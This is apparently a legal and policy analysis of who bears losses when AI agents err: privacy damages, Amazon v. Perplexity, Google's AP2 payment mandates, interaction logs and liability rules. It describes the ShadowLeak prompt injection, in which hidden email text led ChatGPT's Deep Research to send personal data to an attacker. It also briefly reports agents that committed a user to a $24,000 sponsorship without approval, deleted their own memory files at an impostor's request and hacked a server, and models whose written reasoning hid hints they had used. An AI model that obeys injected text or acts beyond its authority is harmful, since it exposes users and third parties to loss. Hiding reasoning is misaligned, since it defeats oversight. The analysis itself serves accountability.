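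Compensation for each person is usually small. In a 2024 case about data that outsiders had collected from Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that losing control of data is itself damage, and suggested that about €100 might be suitable. If a leak exposed 400 people who had written to one user, the company would owe €40,000 at that rate, but very few of those people would hire a lawyer to recover €100. These claims therefore matter mainly when a consumer group can bring many of them together. For the most serious breaches, regulators can also fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the money does not go to the victims.

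### The position in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh the harm. Injury from instructions hidden in an email fits the second condition well, because users can't see the instructions.

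Victims can't sue under the FTC Act, and the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair practice. The FTC's orders also have to be specific. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out its order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order demanded reasonable security without identifying what the laboratory had to do or stop doing. An order against an agent company would be more likely to survive a court challenge if it required a specific measure, such as approval before the agent sends data to a new recipient.

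About 20 states have general privacy laws. Most apply only to businesses above a certain size, so they rarely cover home users or small start-ups, and state attorneys general are the main enforcers. California also lets victims of some data breaches sue for roughly $100 to $800 each without proving a loss. They must show that the business failed to maintain reasonable security and that the breach involved a listed kind of data. The list includes a name together with a Social Security number or medical information, but not personal letters.

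Federal courts require every claimant to show concrete harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court held that the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to third parties could sue over the error. The other 6,332 could not, because nobody outside the company had seen the false label.

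Under this ruling, people whose records an agent could have exposed, but didn't, will usually have no claim for damages in federal court. If a thief did get the records, courts disagree about whether the victim has to wait until someone misuses them to sue. A victim who waits may have to prove that the thief got the data from this leak rather than one of the many others that have exposed the same address.

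### A leak from a connected mailbox

In 2025 the security company Radware demonstrated ShadowLeak, an attack that leaked data from ChatGPT's Deep Research. Deep Research is an agent that gathers material and writes reports. It could open web pages and, if users connected it to Gmail, read their messages.

The researchers sent the mailbox an email containing instructions that a person would not notice. The user then asked the agent to go through the day's emails, as any customer might. The agent read the hidden text along with everything else. It found an employee's name and address in a message from human resources and sent them to a website the researchers controlled.

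The user did not have to open the email, click on anything or approve the action. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so security software on the user's computer or network could not see the data leave. Radware reported the flaw in June, and OpenAI had fixed it by early August. There are no known victims outside the demonstration.

The user bears little fault under the user-conduct test, because they connected a mailbox to a feature that OpenAI offered for that purpose and made an ordinary request. Following the AEPD's advice against permanent authorisations would have shortened the period of risk, but this leak happened during a task that required access. Someone who had connected a work mailbox against their employer's rules would be more at fault, and probably couldn't rely on the household exemption.

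The system-design test favours holding OpenAI responsible. Prompt injection was a well-known danger by then, and an agent summarising emails rarely needs to send their contents to an unfamiliar website. A claimant could propose a safer design in which the agent, while it has access to private mail, opens only web addresses that come from the user or a trusted search service. OpenAI could reply that a research agent is useful partly because it follows links. In Europe, OpenAI would have to prove that its security was appropriate without this restriction. In California, the employee could not claim the fixed damages, because a name and home address are not on the list.

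The mismatch test shows how much more the attack could have taken. Suppose the mailbox held 20,000 messages and the task required only the 60 that had arrived that day. The agent could still read all 20,000 and send information out. OpenAI could have given the agent only the messages from the dates the user asked about, or blocked it from contacting new websites while it read the mail. Google could have helped too by offering a narrower permission, since its usual one for reading Gmail covers the whole mailbox.

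The employee would therefore have a much better case against OpenAI than against the user. If the user had connected a work mailbox, the user's employer might also be responsible for failing to control which agents could read that mailbox.

### *Amazon v. Perplexity* and access against a platform's wishes

Google allowed the connection to Gmail in the Radware demonstration. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, users wanted to give an agent access to their accounts, but Amazon refused.

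The AI search company Perplexity makes Comet, a browser whose assistant can shop in a user's Amazon account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise the company's AI products to use its store. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

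On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that the judge found Perplexity's assistant lacked Amazon's authorisation even if users had given theirs. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which an appeals court had held that users' permission was not enough once Facebook had told a company to stay out. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that the order also required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained. The same appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case.

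On 4 August the Ninth Circuit appeals court cancelled the injunction. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step but never contact Amazon's servers directly. Because of this design, the court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with the help of a tool, so Amazon was unlikely to win an anti-hacking claim against Perplexity.

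The court did not decide whether a user's permission overrides a platform's refusal, because it found that Perplexity had not entered Amazon's computers at all. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court as saying, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The judges also left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's actions under tort law, which includes negligence.

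Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September. The August ruling stands, but it concerned only the temporary order, and the case has gone back to the trial court.

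The ruling could be bad for users, because if they are the ones accessing Amazon, Amazon's remaining complaint may be against them. The court noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate its users' access through its terms of service, so it might close a user's account or sue for breach of contract. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could also bring anti-hacking claims against users. The judges seemed reluctant to allow that, because they worried that Amazon's theory might turn ordinary users of agents into criminals.

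The result could also differ for another agent. Cooley notes that a company might be the one gaining access if it had more control over its agent or if its own servers contacted the website. Many agents run in the cloud rather than on the user's computer. A company that stores a customer's bank password and logs in from its own servers looks more like Power Ventures than Perplexity, so the banks that shut out agents in October may have a stronger case against it than Amazon had against Perplexity.

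Under the GDPR, receiving and analysing the screenshots counts as processing personal data, regardless of who "accessed" the account. The screenshots can show a customer's address and past orders, including gifts sent to other people, and they reach Perplexity's servers even though those servers never contact Amazon. Perplexity would have to keep them secure. If it decided how long to keep them or used them for its own purposes, it would also owe a controller's duties to the customer and the gift recipients.

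## Proving what the user authorised and what the agent did

A user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The shop's records show an order from the user's account, the agent company's records show the instruction not to buy, and the payment company's records show the charge. All three may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the instruction. The example comes from *An AI agent spent your money. Can anyone prove you authorised it?* (Stuff, 2026), written for The Conversation by Aashis Luitel, who teaches AI at the University of the Cumberlands. Luitel explains that the agent may still have the account access that the user approved weeks earlier. The shop can tell that this access works, but it never receives the new instruction.

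A court needs records like these to apply any of the three tests of responsibility. To judge the user's conduct, it needs to know what the user asked for and approved. To judge the design, it also needs to know what the agent read, because hidden text on a web page may explain a step that otherwise looks like a misunderstanding. To find a mismatch between permissions and constraints, it needs to know the agent's settings at the time and who chose them.

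### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as a way to create such records for purchases. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body that develops login standards, said it would write specifications for agent payments based on AP2 and a similar system from Mastercard.

The protocol relies on mandates, which are signed digital records of what a user told an agent it may buy, and on what terms. The signer uses a secret key, and other people can then check which key signed the record and whether anyone has altered it since. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two kinds of mandate:

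- A Checkout Mandate covers the goods. The merchant checks it.
- A Payment Mandate covers the payment. The digital wallet or other company that supplies the card details checks it, as do the merchant's payment processor and, in some cases, the card network.

Either kind can be open or closed. An open mandate sets conditions for a purchase that the agent has yet to find, while a closed mandate covers one exact purchase. The signatures depend on whether the user is there to approve the final cart:

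| Record | If the user is present | If the user is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Open mandates | Not needed | User approves, then the user's key or the agent company's key signs |
| Checkout with items and price | Merchant signs | Merchant signs |
| Closed mandates | User approves, then the user's key or the agent company's key signs | Agent signs with its own key |
| Receipts | Merchant and its payment processor sign | Merchant and its payment processor sign |

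The user gives approval on a "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary code controls rather than a language model.

### One pair of shoes

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample records for a $199 pair of gold trainers, bought while the user is away. The purchase works like this:

1. The agent drafts two open mandates. One allows it to buy a single pair of the shoes, in women's size 9, from a shop called Demo Merchant. The other allows it to pay that shop up to $200. Both expire after an hour.
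2. The user approves the mandates on the trusted surface, for instance with a fingerprint, and leaves.
3. The agent fills a cart. The shop signs a checkout that lists the shoes at $199, with standard shipping and 30-day returns.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates. Each contains a short code calculated from the shop's checkout. The code would change if anyone altered the checkout, so nobody can use the payment for a different cart.
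5. The wallet checks that $199 is within the limit and that the shop is the permitted one. It then releases a payment token.
6. The shop checks the cart against the user's conditions, and its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to that cart. Both issue signed receipts.

If the agent had chosen a $210 pair, the wallet should have refused to release the token.

If the user later disputes the charge, the card network or another arbiter can recalculate the code, check the signatures and check that the receipts match the mandates. If these checks pass, the arbiter has good evidence of the conditions the user approved and the offer the shop made. The first version of AP2, which Google has since replaced, described two disputes over an agent that picks blue shoes instead of red. In one, the user approved the final cart, so the signed cart shows the blue shoes. In the other, the agent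 bought the shoes on its own, and the arbiter can compare the purchase with the user's signed instructions.

The protocol's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. Hidden text could still lead an agent to make a poor choice within its limits, but in this example the agent could buy only one particular pair of shoes from one shop.

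### What a signature can't prove

Wagman accepts that signed mandates are necessary but argues that they are not enough. A signature can prove what the user authorised, but not that the agent understood the user's preferences, acted in the user's interest or was free of outside incentives. An agent that earns commission from a hotel chain could recommend the chain's worst hotel without breaking any condition in the mandate.

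Some misunderstandings happen before anyone signs, because the agent drafts the conditions itself. In AP2's first version, the user signed a plain-language description of the request as the agent understood it. The current version uses conditions that a computer can check, such as permitted items and maximum amounts, which makes automatic checks more reliable. But it has no standard field for the original request, so an arbiter may be unable to tell whether the conditions matched what the user said. Luitel proposes that the agent company keep the original words alongside the conditions.

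The standard conditions also leave out a lot. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) listed refundability among the terms that AP2's first version could record, but the current version has no standard condition for it. Developers can add their own. Without one, a family's mandate could limit the cost of a holiday to $5,000 but could not include Wagman's suggested rule, "nothing nonrefundable without asking me."

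Who holds the signing key also matters. AP2 allows the agent company to sign on the user's behalf after the user approves, and the open mandates in the shoe example are signed this way. In a dispute between the user and the agent company, such a signature is only the company's statement that the user agreed. AP2's other model, in which an outside issuer such as a bank vouches for the approval, would protect the user better.

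Even a perfect set of mandates wouldn't settle who pays. The specification doesn't cover how to resolve disputes, how long companies must keep the records or how anyone can retrieve them, a gap that Stuff also points out. EMVCo, the card networks' standards body, is separately developing a way for companies in a card payment to see what the consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) describes an open standard that records the terms an agent agreed to before a purchase and blocks riskier choices until a person approves them.

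AP2 would have required a mandate for the shirt, so a shop using the protocol should have refused the order. AP2 would not have helped Sebastian Heyneman, because his agent promised money in a message and never reached a checkout.

### Finding where the agent left the task

For cases like Heyneman's, Yao would have courts use the interaction log, the record of the user's instructions, the agent's steps and any approvals. The aim is to find the step at which the agent departed from what the user had authorised. Here is an invented log for a similar case:

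| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 22:05 | The user asks for a speaking slot at a conference, or some meetings |
| 22:06 | The agent starts work with permission to send email. By default, it does not need approval to make promises |
| 01:40 | The agent asks a businessman about speaking slots |
| 02:15 | He replies that anyone who pays $24,000 as a sponsor can speak |
| 02:16 | The agent accepts in the user's name without asking |
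| 07:30 | The user reads the messages and objects |

The agent went beyond the authorised task at 02:16. Its earlier email was an ordinary way to look for a speaking slot. The acceptance still served the user's goal, so Yao would class it as an unauthorised means rather than a new goal of the agent's own.

The 22:06 entry is as important as the 02:16 entry because it shows that the agent was able to accept because of the company's default, not a setting the user had changed. If the businessman's reply had contained hidden instructions, the log would also be evidence against an outsider.

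Yao's list of records for such a log includes prompts, tool calls, approvals, permissions and the state of the system. Combined with Luitel's proposals, it suggests that a useful log should contain:

- the user's exact words, including later corrections, and any conditions the agent derived from them;
- the web pages, emails and offers the agent read, since an injected instruction may appear nowhere else;
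- each action the agent took, with its time and result;
- the agent's permissions at each step, and whether the company or the user set them;
- what each approval screen displayed and how the user responded;
- the version of the model and the company's instructions to it, because the company may change both overnight;
- a reference number for the task that also appears in the shop's and the payment company's records.

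The log also needs protection against later changes, including any by the agent. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, the agent Ash deleted the files that held its memory because an impostor asked it to. Ash could also have deleted a log stored in the same folder.

### How far to trust the log

The agent company usually holds the log and often has the most to lose from what it shows. Yao acknowledges this conflict of interest. Protection against tampering only partly solves it, because the company can leave awkward details out of the log in the first place. Giving the user a copy as the task proceeds would help. Mandates have an advantage here because the shop and the payment companies also hold parts of the evidence.

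Yao proposes that courts draw an adverse inference from missing or selective logs, which means assuming that the missing records would have hurt the company. US federal courts usually can't do this, because their rule on lost electronic records lets a judge tell a jury to make this assumption only if the company intended to deprive the other side of the evidence. A company that deleted its logs carelessly, or never kept any, may avoid the inference. Yao also suggests treating an inadequate log as evidence of a defective design, which is more promising because it does not depend on why the records are missing.

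The length of the records is a more ordinary problem. An agent that takes 200 steps a day produces 18,000 entries in 90 days, and a lawyer who spent 30 seconds on each would need 150 hours. For a single purchase, the lawyer can start at the charge and work backwards, but working backwards is much harder when the agent has gradually changed its behaviour over months. Yao expects the records in a case like the attack on Scott Shambaugh to be scattered across configuration files, scheduled tasks, blog drafts, comments and the logs of several platforms.

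Courts should be particularly cautious about an agent's explanation of its own reasons. In 2025 Anthropic researchers gave models test questions with hints to the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average. Newer models may do better, but a court should not treat such reasoning as a confession or an excuse. Before it hacked the server, Alice's agent wrote that she was asleep and the class might fill up. The commands it sent to the server are much better evidence of what it did.

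Finally, a full log contains sensitive data. It may include a friend's medical news or a client's contract, and the people who wrote them never agreed to their use as evidence. Court cases can also expose records of people with no part in the dispute. In a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and others, a US judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

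Deleting all records quickly would protect privacy but destroy evidence. European customers have 13 months to report an unauthorised payment, so a log deleted after 30 days will often be gone when they need it. A sensible compromise would be to keep records of payments and approvals for at least 13 months and delete most other material sooner, unless the user reports a problem. AP2 also limits how much information is shared by having the agent show each company only the conditions that company needs to check.

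### Who has to produce the evidence

A person who sues normally has to prove the claim, even when the other side holds the records. In American courts, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, but this can cost far more than a dispute over a $30 shirt is worth. Small claims courts and arbitration usually allow far fewer of these demands. In England, parties to a small claim normally exchange only the documents they intend to rely on, so an agent company might never have to reveal a log that hurts its case.

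Payment law puts the burden of proving that a payment was authorised on the bank. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that an American bank may only have to show that the customer gave the agent login details to make payments. The bank may not need the interaction log. In the EU and the UK, a record that someone used the customer's login is not necessarily enough to prove consent, so a signed mandate could matter more there, for either the bank or the customer.

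Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help with an 18,000-entry log. If the company fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The company can request evidence from the claimant too, such as the user's settings or messages.

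These rules apply only to claims under the Directive, which doesn't cover purely financial loss. The European Commission's withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have extended disclosure to fault-based claims, but only for high-risk systems, which probably would not have included most shopping agents.

Europeans can also seek evidence without a lawsuit by asking a company for a copy of their personal data under the GDPR. The request is usually free, and they need not explain why they want the data. The company normally has a month to reply. It can withhold some material to protect other people's rights, but users should be able to get their own instructions and approvals.

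In the United States, Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026, would generally require certain agents that act for users to record their actions in real time. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify or develop standards for proving that a user delegated authority. But Stuff notes that the bill does not expressly require records that connect the agent company, the shop and the payment service. NIST's own project on agent identity will start with agents inside organisations and may consider consumer agents later.

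### From the harmful step to the design choice

Even a complete log may show what an agent did but not why. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that liability is harder to assign because harms are difficult to trace to particular design choices. When an agent accepts a $24,000 sponsorship, no programmer has written code telling it to accept, and the cause might lie in the model's training, the agent company's instructions, the wording of an email or some combination of them.

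An expert could investigate by running the task again with one thing changed. Suppose the agent accepts the sponsorship in 30 of 200 test runs with the company's original instructions, but in only 2 of 200 when the expert removes a line telling it to "close deals quickly". That would be strong evidence that the line contributed. The expert needs repeated runs because the agent can take different steps in response to the same request. The expert also needs the version of the model used that day, so the test may be impossible if the company has discarded it.

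Claims about a missing safeguard are easier to prove because the user doesn't have to explain why the agent acted as it did. A user who argues that the agent should have asked before accepting any debt only needs a log showing that it accepted this one without asking. The user can then argue that an approval request would have prevented the loss. The company could reply that the user would have approved the sponsorship anyway, and the user's earlier instructions and approvals would help a court decide whether to believe the company.

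## Comparing rules for dividing the loss

Records can show that an agent accepted a sponsorship without asking, but a court also needs a rule for who pays. That rule affects behavior before any harm occurs, because a company or user who expects to bear a loss has a reason to prevent it. The law professor Guido Calabresi began the systematic study of this effect in the 1960s, and in 1973 John Brown proved that several quite different rules can lead both sides to take the right amount of care. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) explains the theory with small tables of invented numbers, a method that also works for AI agents.

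### A loss that both sides can prevent

Suppose an agent pays bills from its user's account, and a payment to a fraudster costs $10,000. The agent company can block most of these payments by adding a cap that costs $5 per user a year. The user can check payments before they go out, which takes $60 worth of time a year.

| Care taken | Yearly cost of care | Yearly chance of the loss | Expected loss | Total |
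|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 4% | $400 | $400 |
| Company's cap | $5 | 1% | $100 | $105 |
| User's checks | $60 | 2% | $200 | $260 |
| Both | $65 | 0.5% | $50 | $115 |

The best arrangement has the lowest total cost, whoever pays it. Here that is the cap alone. Without the cap, the checks would be worth their $60 cost because they would save $200, but with it they save only $50.

Now suppose a clearer approval screen reduces the cost of checking to $20. Checks alone would bring the total to $220, and both kinds of care together would bring it to $75, so both sides should take care. The rule of liability determines whether they do:

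| Rule | If checks cost $60 | If checks cost $20 |
|---|---|---|
| User bears the loss | Checks but no cap: $260 | Checks but no cap: $220 |
| Company is strictly liable | Cap but no checks: $105 | Cap but no checks: $105 |
| Company is strictly liable unless the user was at fault | Cap but no checks: $105 | Cap and checks: $75 |
| Company is liable only if it was careless | Cap but no checks: $105 | Cap and checks: $75 |

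If users bear the loss, the company has no reason to spend even $5 on the cap, assuming the cap doesn't win it customers. Users protect themselves as best they can by checking. If the company is strictly liable, it adds the cap, but users who expect a full refund have no reason to check. Skipping checks does no harm when they cost $60 but wastes $30 per user when they cost $20.

A defence of user fault solves this problem. Users will spend $20 on checks to avoid bearing an expected loss of $100. The company still pays for losses that happen despite the checks, so it adds the cap too. But the defence works only if courts expect the right amount of care from users. If a court expected checks that cost $60, users would pay for them to avoid the $100 expected loss, and the total would rise from $105 to $115.

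A negligence rule produces the same care in a different way. The company adds the cap to avoid liability, and users then bear the remaining losses, so they check whenever checking is worthwhile. Comparative fault has the same effect in theory, because each side expects to be the only one at fault if it is careless.

This example also shows a limit of looking for the cheapest cost avoider. Shavell points out that the idea fits accidents that either side could prevent alone, but may mislead when both should act. The company is clearly the cheapest cost avoider here, but when checks cost $20, making it bear every loss means a useful precaution is not taken. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues that in the longer chain of firms behind an agent, a party that faces no liability will probably invest too little in care.

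Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, proposed a test that requires less of courts. The court would decide which side was better placed to compare the cost of precautions with the cost of accidents and act on the result, and would make that side bear the loss. It would not have to calculate the right precautions itself. If only the company can build and test a cap, the company is better placed and would bear the loss.

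### What the example assumes

The figures are calculated for users who know the risk. A user who thinks the yearly chance of loss is one in 1,000 expects to lose $10, and won't spend $20 on checks, let alone $60. If users who underestimate the risk like this bear the loss, neither side takes care and the total is $400, the worst result in the table.

Liability could be almost unnecessary if users saw the risk very clearly. When checks cost $60, a user who bears the loss faces a total cost of $260 without the cap and $100 with it, and so would pay $5 more for an agent with the cap. Companies would add the cap to win these customers. But users would have to know which agents have a cap that works. Shavell thinks customers probably understand the risks of hammers and bicycles fairly well, but not those of complicated modern products. AI agents belong in the second group.

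Victims also have to claim compensation. If only one in 100 does, a strictly liable company expects to pay $4 per user without the cap and $1 with it. The cap costs $5 per user and saves the company only $3, so the company leaves it out. In theory, a court could correct this by awarding each claimant 100 times the loss, but it is hard to imagine a court awarding $1 million for a $10,000 mistake. Group claims or automatic refunds are more realistic.

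Claims are also expensive. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) cites estimates that legal and other administrative costs are at least a dollar for every dollar a victim receives. At that rate, using the courts to move the remaining $100 of expected loss from users to the company would cost about another $100. Deterrence may still justify that cost, but if the only aim were compensation, insurance would be much cheaper.

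Finally, courts have to observe how much care each side took. They can see whether an agent had a cap, but not whether the company did enough research into how its model fails. A company that is liable only for carelessness may neglect whatever courts can't see. It may even avoid studying a danger, because the first results could, as Shavell notes, be evidence that it should have done more. Strict liability avoids this because the company pays whether or not a court can identify the mistake. A defence of user fault creates a smaller version of the problem for users, since courts can't easily judge how much thought a user put into an instruction.

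The choice between strict liability and negligence also affects how many people use an agent. Suppose an agent costs $85 a year to provide, including the cap, and leaves an expected loss of $100, for a full cost of $185. Under negligence the company charges $85, and a user who values the agent at $150 and underestimates the risk will buy it. Under strict liability the company charges $185, and that user will not buy it. Users therefore pay for strict liability through the price, but each pays a known amount instead of risking a $10,000 loss.

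### Who supports which rule

The clearest support for making users bear the loss comes from the banks that rewrote their terms in November, and Robinhood takes the same position for trades by agents. The academic case is narrower. Herbosch would apply negligence law to users who know an agent's risks well and use it recklessly, and Krook thinks negligence claims against users may become more relevant as the dangers of agents become better known.

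Proposals to hold designers liable differ in how far they go. Yao describes the law professor David Vladeck's argument that strict liability may be the only stable rule for advanced AI, because such systems no longer fit the law's assumptions about people acting for others. Herbosch proposes a smaller change, which is to treat poor training data as a manufacturing defect, making the developer strictly liable for it. American courts normally treat it as a design defect. The change would help a user whose agent misreads dates because of faulty data, but not one whose agent has good data and no spending cap.

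Herbosch also argues that society should sometimes bear part of the risk, because improvements in AI benefit people who neither sell nor buy today's systems. That might justify using public money to cover some of the losses caused by self-driving cars that will eventually save lives. The argument seems weaker when a shopping agent books the wrong hotel.

Yao favours sharing fault according to the interaction log. Mukherjee and Chang would judge the user's blame by what the user knew or could have known about the agent's tendencies, so someone who exploits a known weakness to cause harm would be at fault. Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions divides liability for discrimination between developers and deployers according to their relative fault.

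A court could also divide a loss according to the chance that better care would have prevented it. Herbosch suggests borrowing this method from medical cases, in which a patient who lost a chance of recovery receives damages in proportion to that chance. In the example above, the cap reduces the yearly chance of loss from 4% to 1%, so it would have prevented three in four losses. A user who lost $10,000 through an agent without the cap would receive $7,500, even if nobody could show whether the cap would have stopped that payment.

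A fixed limit on the user's loss would extend the approach of Regulation E, with its $50 and $500 limits, to agents' mistakes. Like the refund rights that consumer groups want for scam victims, it would let people know in advance the most they could lose. But a limit low enough to protect an ordinary household would give it almost no reason to check. With the company's spending cap in place, checks reduce the chance of loss by half a percentage point, so a user would spend $20 on them only if their own share of the loss was above $4,000. This weak incentive is a serious drawback if checks are cheap and effective, but it doesn't matter if they aren't worth making.

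Some European scholars want compulsory insurance or guarantee funds because it is hard to prove what caused an AI system's mistake. Yao replies that insurance determines who pays but not who is responsible, and may make companies less careful unless their liability depends on safeguards. Insurers can help keep companies careful if they can observe the safeguards. A fair premium for the invented agent would be $400 per user without the spending cap and $100 with it, so spending $5 on the cap would lower the premium by $300. The company loses this incentive if the insurer can't tell the two designs apart.

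The remaining option is to set safety rules in advance, as the EU does for high-risk systems in its AI Act. A regulator could require every agent that makes payments to have a spending cap. Shavell explains that regulation does not depend on the company being able to pay damages, but the state has to find out what companies are doing, including those that never cause harm. Under liability, victims supply information they already have. A spending cap rule is easy to enforce because an inspector can test the software, but a rule that users must read approval screens would be almost impossible to enforce.

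### How mock jurors divided the blame

Shared fault also depends on who assigns the percentages. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave each of 199 Americans two of four invented cases. One case involved data loss, and in another, fraudsters used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. Participants divided fault among the victim, the person using the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI system, then divided it again after learning that the AI could not legally be at fault.

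In the first round, 36% of participants put some blame on the AI. In the second, much of that blame went to people rather than to the company. Between 27% and 73% of the relevant answers moved some of it to the victim or the user, depending on how the researchers counted. That range is too wide to show how large the effect is, and real jurors, who hear evidence and discuss it, might answer differently. But the shift of blame toward users and victims is worrying for consumers, who are often both.

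Suppose a juror puts 20% of the fault for a $10,000 loss on the agent, 70% on the company and 10% on the consumer. If the rule shifts the agent's share to the company, the consumer recovers $9,000. If it shifts that share to the consumer, they recover $7,000, although their conduct is the same.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. The victim could collect the full award from any one of them. This would help a stranger if jurors shifted blame to a user with no money, because the stranger could collect from the company. It would not help a consumer who is both user and victim, since the court would still deduct the consumer's own share. A better remedy for that problem may be to tell jurors at the start that the agent's behaviour is evidence about the people who designed and used it, so that they never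 assign the agent a share of the blame.

In a third round, the researchers explained some of the legal rules and showed participants how their percentages would change each party's payment. Few participants moved their percentages across a threshold that changed who got paid. Those who did gave reasons other than the payments, such as a new assumption about the facts. A court therefore couldn't rely on jurors' explanations to tell whether the money had influenced them.

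### What insurers did in 2026

Until recently, ordinary business insurance covered many losses from AI because the policies didn't exclude them. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that lawyers call this "silent AI", after the "silent cyber" cover that insurers found in their policies about 20 years ago. Insurers responded by excluding hacking losses from standard policies and selling separate cyber insurance.

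In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three:

- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that typically includes defamation.
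- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from policies that cover a company's products and finished work.

The first form defines generative AI as systems that learn from data and can create content such as text or code, which probably includes most agents. A company with that exclusion might have no cover if its agent published a false accusation or turned off a customer's heating. The exclusions make less difference to a wrong holiday booking, because general liability policies were never meant to cover purely financial losses. Companies insure against those losses mainly through professional liability policies. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that AI exclusions are spreading in those policies too, often without customers noticing.

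It isn't clear how many insurers will use the new forms. Jergler reports that more of them were asking state regulators for permission to do so, but that the effect would be visible only as policies came up for renewal. In August, Rosanes (2026) reported in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that there were 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force and no replacement cover from insurers with ordinary state licenses.

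Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because one flaw can affect every copy of an agent at once. Suppose 100,000 users each have a 1% yearly chance of losing $10,000. If the losses are independent, an insurer can expect to pay about $10 million every year. If they all come from a single flaw that has a 1% chance of appearing each year, the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one. The average is the same, but few insurers could survive the bad year. Insurers also have little history from which to estimate the 1%.

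Broad AI exclusions in insurance policies can also make it unclear which losses are covered. If an employee sends a defamatory email that an agent drafted, the insurer and the company could argue for years about whether the harm arose "out of" AI. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warning of "real confusion and uncertainty". Marsh earns money by arranging cover, but the concern is reasonable because so much office software contains AI.

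Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers now state expressly that their commercial policies cover AI, while American insurers concentrate on exclusions. However, Yao notes that the insurer HSB introduced AI liability cover for small businesses in the United States in March. A law requiring every agent company to buy insurance would work only if enough insurers were willing to sell it, which is still doubtful in America.

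### Chip cards and the security of customers' devices

Wagman sees the card industry's move to chips as a model for AI agents. A criminal can copy a card's magnetic stripe fairly easily, while a chip produces a new code for each payment. In the United States, the bank that issued the card used to bear most losses from counterfeit cards in shops. From October 2015, the loss generally moved to the shop's side if a criminal used a copy of a chip card in a shop without a chip terminal. Shops could avoid this loss by buying a terminal.

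This rule was easy to apply because it depended on one visible fact, so nobody had to decide whether the shop had behaved reasonably. Payment companies could write a similar rule for agents based on signed mandates. A shop that accepted an agent's order without a valid mandate would bear the loss if the user disputed it. If the shop had checked the mandate but the agent company had signed it without the user's approval, the agent company would pay.

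The comparison has limits. The chip rule moved losses between businesses, and federal law already protected cardholders from most of them, whereas users of agents have no such protection against an agent's mistakes. Chips also solved a narrow problem, and many fraudsters moved to online payments, where a chip doesn't help. No device can certify that an agent chose well, for example that a hotel is close enough to the beach, so a rule of this kind suits missing approvals and stolen identities much better than poor judgement.

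In 2005 US regulators told banks that a password alone was too weak for risky online transactions. Many banks began showing customers a picture they had chosen, to prove that the website was genuine. Within a year researchers had shown how a fake site could relay the picture from the real one, and customers in user studies typed their passwords even when the picture was missing. The safeguard depended on customers' attention, much like the approval screens that agent companies now use.

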